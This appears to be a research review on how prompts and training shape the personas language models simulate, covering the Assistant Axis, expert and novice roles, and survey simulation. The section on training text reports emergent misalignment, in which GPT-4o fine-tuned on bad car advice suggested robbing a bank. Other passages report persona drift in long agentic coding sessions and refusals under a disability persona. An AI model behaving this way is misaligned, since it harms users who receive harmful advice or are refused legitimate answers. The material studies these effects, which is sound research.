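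They then used principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among several hundred role vectors. The direction of greatest variation was very similar in all three models. Characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The models' default Assistant was almost at the professional extreme, but closer to the middle on the other main directions. In these models' representations, characters apparently differ most in how much they resemble the Assistant.

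For their experiments, Lu and colleagues defined this direction more simply, as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average for all fully played roles. They call it the Assistant Axis. In ordinary chat replies, even all the persona directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and much of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the reply.

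Post-training doesn't seem to have created the axis. When the researchers ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma through its base model, the main directions were nearly identical, though some agreement was expected because both models were processing the same text. The researchers also had the base versions of Gemma and Llama complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering the models towards the Assistant end of the axis produced more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis probably began as a distinction between kinds of human character, and post-training added associations such as being an AI.

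Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis affects a model's stated identity by asking questions such as "Who are you?" in 50 of the roles in which models usually still identify as AI. When the researchers steered the activations away from the Assistant end, all three models gave other identities more often. In the economist role, Qwen's answers had given Alibaba as its origin, but under steering they gave São Paulo as its birthplace. In the debugger role, it identified as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Gemma's new identities tended to be nonhuman, while Llama's were split about evenly between human and nonhuman. Under even stronger steering, Llama and Gemma began to produce mystical, poetic prose.

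The axis therefore causally influences the identity the model claims, which a probe alone could not have established. This doesn't establish that the axis also influences the model's opinions or factual answers. For example, answers to the identity questions don't show whether the economist from São Paulo would disagree with the one from Alibaba about rent control.

The Assistant can persist under a new name. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined the much smaller Gemma-3-4B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. They compared the default Assistant with four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories that the model wrote. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least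 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every role. Another, which leads the model to describe itself as artificial, was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the role. Most features of this kind were almost absent from the story characters.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that a model assigned a role keeps a core of Assistant features and adds the role's style and subject matter, and they report similar results in Llama-3.1-8B. This supports the weak reading of a change of speaker. Testing four roles in a small model can't establish whether larger models do the same, but the contrast with story characters suggests that "You are a dog" and "Write a story about a dog" produce quite different kinds of speaker.

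### Which messages move the Assistant

All these roles were given as explicit instructions. In the part of their study closest to ordinary prompt wording, Lu and colleagues gave the model no system prompt and no role. Another AI model played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. They measured where each reply fell on the Assistant Axis. Replies about coding and writing stayed near the Assistant end, while those in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved well away from it.

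They then converted each of 15,000 user messages into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, and used it to predict the position of the reply that followed. The embeddings accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far each reply had moved from the one before.

If each message had shifted the model from its previous position, the message should have predicted the size of the shift. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on the previous position. That conclusion is reasonable, but neither calculation used the previous position as a predictor, and what a user says next depends on the conversation so far.

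The messages that kept the model close to the Assistant were requests for well-defined tasks (a checklist, for example), technical questions, requests to edit or refine something, and practical how-to questions. Messages of the following kinds moved it away:

- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings, for instance by accusing it of hedging because of its training
- demanding a description of what its experience is like
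- asking for creative writing in a particular voice
- disclosing emotional vulnerability, as one simulated user did in describing how their hands shook at a pottery class

The messages in this list don't have to name a role, so a prompt can evidently move a model along the axis without naming one. But some of that movement could be a change in the reply rather than in the speaker. The researchers measured the axis on the reply itself, and the same person would write very differently to someone in distress than to someone asking about eigenvalues. The high R² may also be due in large part to the choice of subjects, since a formula that could only distinguish coding from therapy would already predict much of the difference.

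Accurate prediction from the prompt isn't specific to personas, either. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) accurately predicted the average activations of a model's answer from its activations on the prompt, across hundreds of thousands of ordinary chat prompts and without reference to any persona. It also predicted one model's answer activations from a different model's activations on the prompt. The prompt determines much about the answer, so almost any activation direction that varies with subject or tone should be fairly predictable.

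The finding that coding keeps a model in its Assistant persona may apply only to short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models on much longer coding sessions, in which they worked through many steps as agents, and found that the behaviour of some drifted substantially. The drift mostly affected how the models identified themselves and the register they used. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one barely changed.

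Danilov and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of a cue. They rewrote each of 100 everyday messages 25 times, each time to express a different emotion directed at the model, the user or someone else. One feature was strongly active when the model was immersed in a role or a story, but in only about 4% of the samples where it answered as the ordinary Assistant. This rate was highest, at 23%, for messages in which the user expressed stress. In some cases where the feature was active, the Assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. Steering against the feature restored its usual manner.

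This evidence combines an unannounced cue, a change in the model's internal activity and a causal test. The resulting behaviour is hard to explain as a sensible reply to a stressed user and looks more like a change in the speaker the model is simulating. However, most of the emotional messages did not produce the effect, and the rewritten messages added new content as well as new wording.

### Villains in the training text

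The clearest evidence that a persona can affect many behaviours at once comes from experiments that change a model's training. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The model then misbehaved in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

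Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that became more active after this training. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained versions. Their explanation is that simulating a villainous character makes the bad advice more likely, so training on the advice strengthens the simulation and makes the character's other bad behaviour more likely too.

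Later work supports this account. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar steering effects in four open models and traced the features to web stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses the concern that researchers are only describing the effects of harmful training after the fact. That study extracted its persona directions before any such training and compared their effects with those of random directions.

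This is the mechanism Joshi and colleagues proposed for truthfulness, but with a villain instead of an honest speaker. However, a few thousand training examples are far stronger evidence about a speaker than the phrasing of one question. *The Persona Selection Model* also acknowledges that features a network learned from human text may be easier to interpret than those it acquired in post-training, so current tools may be biased towards finding the persona-like parts of a network.

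### The missing test with paraphrases

Few of these experiments deal with the ordinary case, in which someone rephrases a question without changing its meaning and gets a different answer. Lu and colleagues predicted positions on the axis from a summary of each message's meaning. A good paraphrase should barely alter that summary, so their formula would place the replies to the original and the paraphrase at almost the same point. Danilov and colleagues varied the wording of their role prompts, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", but they did so to discard features that depended on the wording.

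Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, asked four small open models to rate their agreement with political statements from 1 to 7, then reworded the statements without changing their meaning, for instance by switching between active and passive voice. Rewording typically shifted Gemma-3-4B's rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, depending on the kind of change, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points from sampling alone. The larger version of each model was less sensitive to rewording.

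To find where the shift took place, they used activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on the rewritten statement but replaced its activations at the last token of the prompt with those from the original statement. Doing this in the middle and later layers often restored the original rating. This shows where the network carries the difference but not what caused it, because by that point the activations hold nearly everything the network needs to choose its rating, including any effect of the speaker, the topic or the form of the sentence.

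Huang and colleagues did not test whether the rewrites moved the model along a persona direction. Someone could test this by finding the direction beforehand, collecting paraphrases that change the answer, and then correcting the activations along that direction alone. If this restored the original answer, and an equally large correction in a random direction did not, that would be good reason to think the paraphrase had changed the simulated respondent.

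## Assigned expert roles: tone, skill and accuracy

A prompt that begins "You are a physicist" names the speaker, which a paraphrase doesn't do. If wording can change who a model answers as, the effect should be easiest to see with prompts like this. They may change an answer's vocabulary, length and caution, and how much specialist knowledge it displays. Many people write them in the hope of getting more accurate answers too, but an answer can sound like a physicist's without being more accurate.

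Naming a profession in the prompt doesn't give the network new knowledge or skill. If the network can't solve a problem whichever speaker it simulates, it will also fail when simulating a physicist, though its answer may use better terminology. But a network can have knowledge that the speaker it is simulating wouldn't show, as when Joshi and colleagues' toy network imitated an unreliable source. In a case like that, an expert role could improve the answer by making the network more likely to simulate a speaker who gives the true result. How much an expert role can help therefore depends on how much of the network's skill goes unused when it simulates the default speaker, usually the Assistant.

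### Early hopes and doubts

The first large studies appeared in 2023. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, a smaller open chat model, with prompts that included the phrase "If you were a" and a role. One task was MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Among the expert roles, both models generally did best when the role's field matched the exam's subject, less well when it was a neighbouring subject, and worst when it was unrelated.

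We would expect that order if the role changed the speaker. But ChatGPT did about as well in neutral roles, such as "student" or "average person", as in the role of an expert in a neighbouring subject, so part of the difference came from ChatGPT doing worse as an expert in an unrelated subject. A role such as "high school computer science expert" also reveals what the exam is about. When Salewski and colleagues switched to MMLU's official prompt, which names the subject, accuracy rose, and they suggest that the name may have been a clue.

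Their results for age show more clearly how a role can hide knowledge. They asked the models to describe types of car in 45 words as speakers aged 2 to 20, removed the cars' names, and had an image classifier match the descriptions to photographs of 196 types. The classifier was right about 4% of the time with the descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a two-year-old and 54.9% of the time with those it wrote as a 20-year-old. The reading level of the descriptions rose from roughly third grade to tenth. ChatGPT's network was the same throughout, but as a two-year-old it described different cars in much the same words.

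Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, found that roles could also lower a model's accuracy on reasoning tests. They assigned 19 social identities to four models and tested them on 24 datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, law and medicine. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 33% lower on average as "a physically-disabled person" than as "an able-bodied person", although it rejected the idea that disability affects mathematical ability when asked directly. Refusals to answer, often citing the disability, made up 58% of its errors in this role. Large gaps between some pairs of identities remained on questions that the model answered under both, so refusals don't explain all of the differences. The role of "a human", which implies nothing unusual about ability, made no significant difference.

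*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct challenge to expert prompting. The study tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with four families of open models. The roles included relationships, such as mother and friend, and 112 occupations. No role did significantly better than using no role, and some did worse. Matching the role to the question's subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points on average. Pei told The Markup (2024) that the team had expected engineer roles to do better on engineering questions.

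Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy would rise considerably if someone could pick the best of 162 roles separately for each question. This is weak evidence of hidden skill, because accuracy would also rise if the roles only reshuffled the model's guesses. At least one of 162 random guesses at a four-option question will almost certainly be right. The researchers' methods for predicting the best role did little better than choosing at random, and for one model they did worse.

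### More depth, less clarity

Multiple-choice tests can't measure most of a role's effect on tone. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question without a role, as a general expert in the field, and in more specific roles chosen to suit the question. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. For the specific roles, the table shows those that a third model selected from a shortlist. The overall score also includes relevance and whether time-sensitive facts were correct.

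| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.69 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.63 | 4.37 |
| Selected specific role | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.81 | 4.38 |

The overall scores are almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss of clarity roughly cancel out. Answers in the specific roles were also longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. This helped slightly when the user wanted advice, for example about chest pain. Advice answers averaged 4.40 with the selected role and 4.38 without a role. When the user wanted an explanation, such as how raising interest rates lowers inflation, answers without a role scored higher, at 4.44 against 4.32.

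Xiao and colleagues wrote the role prompts to encourage professional terminology and specialist framing, so some of the change in the depth score comes from the model doing what the prompt asked. They also warn that a model acting as judge may favour long or professional-sounding answers. For both reasons, the depth score shouldn't be read as a measure of added knowledge. The accuracy score, which comes closest to measuring correctness, didn't improve.

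Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a similar split between tasks. They used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that a model judge scores out of ten. Expert roles raised the average score by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but lowered it by 0.65 for coding. In one writing task, a role led the model to add a subject line and a list of specific requests to an email, which raised its score from 7 to 9. Hu et al. attribute the gain on science questions to structured formatting that the judge preferred, not to new facts.

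A "safety monitor" role also made a model more cautious, raising its refusal rate for attempts to bypass its safety rules from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. In a maths example, however, a small model correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice when it had no role, but miscounted the outcomes when told it was a maths expert. One example proves little, since sampling alone can produce such an error, but it illustrates how a model can sound like a confident mathematician and still get the maths wrong.

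### Accuracy on repeated tests

Sampling makes a model's answers vary, so a fair test of accuracy needs many attempts. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the Wharton business school, reports that the school's Generative AI Labs gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard questions from another, with 25 attempts at each question. The subjects included science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently improve accuracy, and assigning the role of a physics expert for physics questions made little difference. Any gains were small and limited to particular models.

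Assigning a less knowledgeable role often lowered accuracy. Telling the model to respond like a toddler did so in four of the six models. Assigning the wrong kind of expert role sometimes lowered accuracy too, partly because the model declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. In some cases this happened in more than 10 of 25 attempts.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more favourable results for expert roles. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. But they also tried details that should be irrelevant, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is red", and some of these lowered accuracy by almost 30 points. That figure exaggerates the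 typical effect because they reported the worst of twelve names or six colours for each task, but a separate analysis found that such details also lowered accuracy on average.

It is hard to see how a favourite colour could make a speaker worse at algebra, so this looks more like a prompt artifact. But the content of a role does matter beyond the ordinary effects of rewording. An earlier study, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024), compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. This comparison can't establish that a role makes the model more or less skilled.

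Small differences between roles are hard to trust. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, tested 41 personas on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions with five open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used all 48 combinations of four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. For a given persona, the average difference in accuracy between two of these settings ranged from 1.0 points in one model to 6.6 in another. In Zheng and colleagues' study, matching an expert to the subject raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a researcher who tested one setting could easily miss the gain or find the opposite.

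Guerra-Solano and Li also checked whether a persona kept answering the same questions correctly. Of the questions that a persona in the largest model got right in at least one setting, it got only about 47% right in all 48. This is a demanding standard, since one unlucky answer at a high temperature is enough to fail it. The best and worst personas also changed between a stable setting and an unstable one, which is more worrying for research on roles. The format of the question generally caused more instability than the temperature did, so a ranking that puts lawyers above biologists may mostly reflect how the researchers laid out the question.

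### Why roles lower accuracy more easily than they raise it

Expert roles rarely add much accuracy, while some less able roles reduce it a lot. The mixture of speakers from the Bayesian formula offers a simple explanation. Post-training rewards the Assistant for correct answers, so by default the model may already answer about as well as it can. Suppose the Assistant gets 80% of the questions on an exam right, and the best speaker the network can simulate gets 85%. If a role moves a fifth of the weight from the Assistant to that expert, accuracy rises by 1 percentage point. If it moves the same weight to a novice who gets 30% right, accuracy falls by 10 points. Moving all the weight would raise accuracy by 5 points with the expert and lower it by 50 with the novice.

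A model can answer "about as well as it can" and still score low. According to Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, a model asked the same hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times. The model could sometimes answer those questions correctly and had plenty of room to improve, but expert roles didn't consistently make it right more often. The explanation works only if the Assistant was already as capable as the expert and the same unreliable network limited both.

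This account predicts larger gains where the default speaker is weaker, and some evidence supports this. In several of the subjects that Salewski and colleagues show in detail, Vicuna did better in expert roles than in neutral ones, while ChatGPT, a stronger model, gained less. A base model should gain the most, since nothing in its training favours a correct speaker, but these studies tested chat models and other instruction-tuned models.

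Some of the gains reported by Luz de Araujo and colleagues fit less well. When Llama-3.1-70B was given the role of an expert in a fairly specific field, such as ancient history, it improved significantly on 37% of tasks and got significantly worse on none. Larger models also benefited more from specific expert roles than smaller ones, although we might expect them to have less unused skill. However, another model chose each expert after reading the question. For a maths question, the role might be an expert in "properties of the ceiling function", which suggests how to approach the problem. The Assistant could use that hint without becoming anyone else, so this would be a change of reply. Fixed roles such as "expert in math", which reveal much less about how to solve a problem, had no significant effect overall.

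Hu and colleagues describe a different kind of exception in two models trained on a stronger model's worked reasoning. Almost any role improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science tasks, and a matching expert was no better than a random one. Hu and colleagues think the longer prompt triggered more of the reasoning the models had learned. Because the gain didn't depend on which role the prompt named, it is poor evidence for a change of speaker.

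In Hu and colleagues' tests on MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a very short expert description and 66.3% with a long one. A lack of room for improvement doesn't explain this drop. They suggest that the description pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This would explain why the longer description lowered accuracy more, but they didn't test it inside the network. The score would also fall if the simulated expert knew less than the Assistant, or if the prompt were merely distracting.

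### Acting less able

The losses under novice roles may have another explanation. A model told to respond like a toddler may still be answering as the Assistant, which gives a toddler's answer because it has understood that the user wants one. In that case the speaker hasn't changed, and the lower score comes from following the instruction. Gupta and colleagues came close to requesting this in one of their three instructions, which told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". With the most damaging instruction, the average drop for the physically disabled persona was 53%, compared with 40% across all three.

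Hu and colleagues' comparison of models also gives this reading some support. The models trained most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy on MMLU when given an expert role. Following an instruction to act like an expert should not in itself make a model less accurate, but a model that responds more to the prompt could also change speaker more.

The results of Gupta and colleagues' attempts to undo the losses are harder to explain by obedience alone. They told ChatGPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the role's abilities as equal to any human's. These instructions had little or no effect, and in one comparison the last of them widened the gap. If the model had been underperforming only to match what the user seemed to want, a clear instruction to the contrary should have helped. Changing the description of the speaker did help, for instance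 to "a physically disabled historian" for questions about history. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well. These results are roughly what we would expect from a change of speaker, since "historian" is strong evidence about what the speaker knows, although it could also be a more effective way of asking for a competent answer. An older model like this one may also have been bad at following several instructions at once.

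*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked models to take a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders. The real pupils averaged 68.7%, while the models scored close to perfect. The most advanced models approached 98%, so greater capability made them worse at the role. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than the models did. These results are a problem for both readings, because, judged by accuracy, the prompt mostly failed either to change the speaker or to make the Assistant act younger.

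Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect when they varied the speaker's education. Each step up, from "uneducated" through primary school to graduate level, raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points. That is about 3.5 points over five steps, probably far less than the real difference between such people on university-level questions. Accuracy often followed the expected order in the largest Llama and Gemma models, but mostly didn't in the smaller ones or the Qwen models. So a novice role can lower accuracy, but it won't necessarily do so, or do so by a realistic amount.

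*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) uses the term "competence leakage" for cases where a simulated learner shows knowledge that it shouldn't have. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model can't "unknow" a method of solving problems, so expert habits continue to shape its reasoning when it plays a beginner. Another possible cause is that the training text contains few examples of real beginners getting problems wrong. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' step-by-step reasoning with that of real learners and found the models too wordy, too coherent and too focused on reaching the solution. It suggests this may be because experts wrote most of the solutions the models learned from.

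The opposite error also occurs. *StudentSim* (2026) reports that models simulating chess students sometimes solved problems beyond the student's level and sometimes missed ones the student would have solved. This difficulty in matching a student's level may help explain why a toddler role lowered accuracy on graduate questions while a fifth-grader role had so little effect on a reading test. A toddler would know none of the answers, so the model only has to be wrong or give up. To play a fifth-grader well, it has to correctly answer the same two-thirds of the questions that a fifth-grader would.

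The pattern of a model's errors is therefore more informative than their number. If a novice role changes the speaker, the errors should resemble those of a particular kind of novice, who repeats the same misconception across related questions but still gets the easy ones right. An Assistant that is only trying to look less able could lose just as many points by making mistakes at random. However, an Assistant that acted well enough would also make the novice's mistakes, and its answers alone would not distinguish the two explanations.

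## Assigned identities: opinions, values and survey answers

Researchers can use an exam's answer key to check whether a model in the role of a physicist gets the physics right. Opinions have no answer key, but researchers can compare the model's answers with survey responses from real people. If they tell a model to answer as a retired teacher in Ohio, for example, they can compare its views on immigration with those of retired teachers. If the prompt really changes the speaker, the model's opinions should move towards those of the people it describes, and by about the right amount.

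As with the novice roles, a good match wouldn't show whether the model is simulating a retired teacher or the Assistant is still answering. The Assistant could keep its own views and estimate what a retired teacher would say, as a pollster might.

### Silicon samples

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called silicon sampling. The researchers wrote a short first-person backstory for each of thousands of real respondents to large US surveys, using sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican." In their best-known test, the backstory ended with an unfinished sentence about how the person had voted for president. GPT-3 assigned a probability to each of the two candidates' names, and the researchers counted the more likely name as the simulated vote. GPT-3 was a base model with no Assistant persona, so it was only continuing a document that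 the respondent seemed to have written.

The method also corrects for the fact that people who write on the internet aren't a representative sample. If b is a backstory, the share of votes for a candidate is

P(vote) = Σ_b P(vote | b) × P(b)

This is the earlier mixture of speakers, except that the researcher sets the weights P(b) by drawing the backstories from a representative survey. The network only has to estimate P(vote | b), the probability that a person with that backstory votes a given way, and reweighting the backstories can't correct errors in that estimate.

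GPT-3's simulated votes agreed with the real ones 85% of the time for the 2012 election, 87% for 2016 and 89% for 2020, even though its training data ended in 2019. The backstories included each person's party and ideology, which makes these figures less impressive. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans, whose votes are easy to predict, but between 53% and 62%, little better than chance, among independents who leaned towards neither party.

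In another test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe each party's supporters, as real respondents had done. Human judges were equally likely to attribute GPT-3's lists and the real ones to a person. They guessed the writer's own politics correctly for 53% of GPT-3's lists and 60% of the real ones, compared with 33% by chance. Argyle and colleagues concluded that the model contains many patterns of opinion rather than a single political bias, and that the backstory selects among them.

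### Default opinions and caricatures

About six months later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They compared nine models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research poll questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their score is 1 when two sets of answers match, and it falls towards 0 the further one set would have to move along the response scale to become the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, and half of a group picks the first and half the second. A model that always picks the first is half a step away on average, out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83. A model that always picks the fourth scores 0.17.

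With no identity in the prompt, the base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people, though the differences were modest. For example, text-davinci-003 had a similarity score of 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with the very conservative. On most questions, this model also gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, such as approval of Joe Biden. Liberals disagree with each other far more than that, and Santurkar and colleagues describe the model's answers as almost a caricature.

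The researchers then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. The prompt gave the identity as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biographical reply, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models moved somewhat closer to the group's answers, but every group tended to gain by a similar amount, so the groups that a model had represented worst were still behind. The gains are probably overstated, since the researchers used whichever format worked best on each question, and someone without the human answers wouldn't know which one to choose.

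More recent models still don't match human respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that simulated samples from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 differed meaningfully from human ones. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), naming a country only partly reproduced its people's values, and the simulated answers varied much less than the real ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) found that models understated the differences between societies with every prompt wording tested.

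Simulated answers therefore seem to vary too little, both within groups and between them. We might expect this if naming an identity only partly shifts the model away from a very predictable Assistant. It would also happen if the Assistant cautiously reported each group's most typical answer, as a pollster might.

### Measuring the effect of one attribute

How closely a model's answers match a survey depends on many things, including how the model would have answered with no assigned identity. To isolate the effect of one attribute, researchers ask the same question twice, changing only that attribute, and calculate the difference in the log-odds of the answers.

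Suppose we ask a model whether it supports rent control, and it answers yes with probability 80% when the prompt includes "You rent your home" and 60% when the prompt includes "You own your home".

| Persona | Probability of yes | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a home | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Owns a home | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |

The effect of renting is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. The subtraction removes anything that adds the same amount to both log-odds, such as a tendency to answer yes. Log-odds also allow a fair comparison between questions, since the same shift in log-odds changes the percentage much less when an answer is already close to certain.

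*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* used this measure for 57 attributes, including age, country, religious belief, risk tolerance and an interest in pottery. It covered seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and its post-trained version. The researchers looked for a rule to predict an attribute's effect in the post-trained model from its effect in the base model. The simplest rule multiplies every effect by the same number. A more detailed rule has a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question. The researchers fitted both rules on 181 questions and tested them on 45 new ones.

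The single multiplier predicted persona effects fairly well, scoring between about 0.64 and 0.79 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than predicting no effect. The separate multipliers helped reliably in only two pairs, and in the better of these, OLMo-3, they reduced the typical error only from 1.05 to 1.01 log-odds. Persona effects can therefore be predicted on new questions, but each prediction starts from the base model's effect on the same question. The result shows that post-training changes a persona's opinions in a fairly regular way, but not that those opinions are stable from one question to the next.

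The regularities didn't transfer well between models. When the researchers fitted the separate multipliers on one pair of models and applied them to another, adjusting only their overall strength, the predictions were worse than those of a single multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. Predicting one model's persona effects directly from another's gave a median score of 0.47. The same persona, such as an entrepreneur or a churchgoer, apparently has somewhat different effects on different models.

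Rewording the persona prompt caused a similar problem within a single model. The original prompts addressed the model as "you", while the reworded ones described a respondent in the third person. In all six pairs tested, multipliers fitted to the new wording predicted answers better than the old ones did. The two sets of multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mostly because they shared a high average. With the average removed, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.63. The wording had changed which attributes mattered most, so a researcher who finds a large effect of religion with one template can't assume it will be large with another. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt often had a much smaller effect.

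A trait's effect also depends on what else the prompt contains. In the base models, a trait had only 2% to 10% as much effect in a full profile as in a short statement. The other details may have already established most of what the trait would imply about the person, or one line may have less influence in a long prompt. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

### A responsive model can be a worse respondent

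A model whose answers change more with the persona does not necessarily simulate people better. The same study compared models' answers with the Pew data that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled. In six of eight comparisons, the version of a model that responded more to personas fitted the human answers worse. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so responsiveness itself may not be the cause.

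Much of the problem was overconfidence. After the researchers divided all of a model's log-odds by one number, chosen to fit human answers, the disadvantage almost disappeared. This kind of correction makes a caricature less extreme, but it can't change which group the model predicts is more likely to agree with a statement. The models got the direction of the difference between two groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers split the human respondents into two halves, the halves agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Noisy survey data therefore can't explain the models' errors, which are more serious than exaggeration because they reverse real differences between groups.

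### How a prompt names an identity

A prompt can identify the same woman as "a Hispanic woman", "a person of race Hispanic and gender female", or "Ms. Hernandez". In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) combined these three ways of naming an identity with three ways of assigning it. The prompt told the model that it was this person, asked it to think of such a person, or presented an interview in which the person had already stated their race and gender. They tested all nine combinations for 15 groups on five open chat models.

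Names and the interview format generally worked best, leading to less stereotyped self-descriptions and to survey answers closer to those of the real groups. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted words that a model used significantly more often for one group than for a reference group, and checked how varied the descriptions were. Results were worst for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas. Up to 10.5% of responses for Hispanic personas were not in English, although every prompt was in English, compared with at most 0.8% for the other racial and ethnic groups.

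Lutz and colleagues suggest that, in the training text, an explicit label is more closely tied to generalisations about the group than a name is. This fits the Bayesian account quite well. A passage containing the words "a Hispanic woman" is often about Hispanic women as a category, whereas one about Ms. Hernandez is usually about something she did. A human reader would take both phrases to identify the same person, but they suggest different kinds of document, and therefore different kinds of speaker.

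A simpler explanation is that a surname is a weaker cue than an explicit label. If explicit labels move a model's answers past the real group's opinions, a weaker cue would leave them closer to those opinions and produce fewer stereotypes. To tell these explanations apart, someone would need to compare a name with an explicit label that moved the answers equally far from the default.

### Telling a model it is Korean, or asking in Korean

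The language of a prompt can also indicate an identity. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, took 600 questions from an online forum for advice about relationships, family, friends and work. They asked eight models to answer in English as a native speaker of another language, and separately translated the questions into that language and let the models answer in it. They did this for 12 languages and translated the second set of answers back into English to compare the advice.

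One person asked about a boyfriend who always responded to feedback with "I didn't mean to". Answering as a native Korean speaker writing in English, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him to take responsibility and stop defending himself. When it answered in Korean, it made much the same point about the effect of his actions, but also expressed hope that he wouldn't hear the feedback as an attack. In a separate task, the models chose between three kinds of action.

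| Prompt | Confront | Redirect | Disengage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| English, native-speaker persona | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Redirecting means something like seeking a compromise or raising the matter differently. Both the persona and the change of language moved the average answer away from confrontation, but the change of language moved it about three times as far. The persona's answers also used more warm, sociable words but gave less concrete help. The recommended action still shifted in the same direction when the researchers tried two other wordings of the persona, and when they kept only the most accurate translations.

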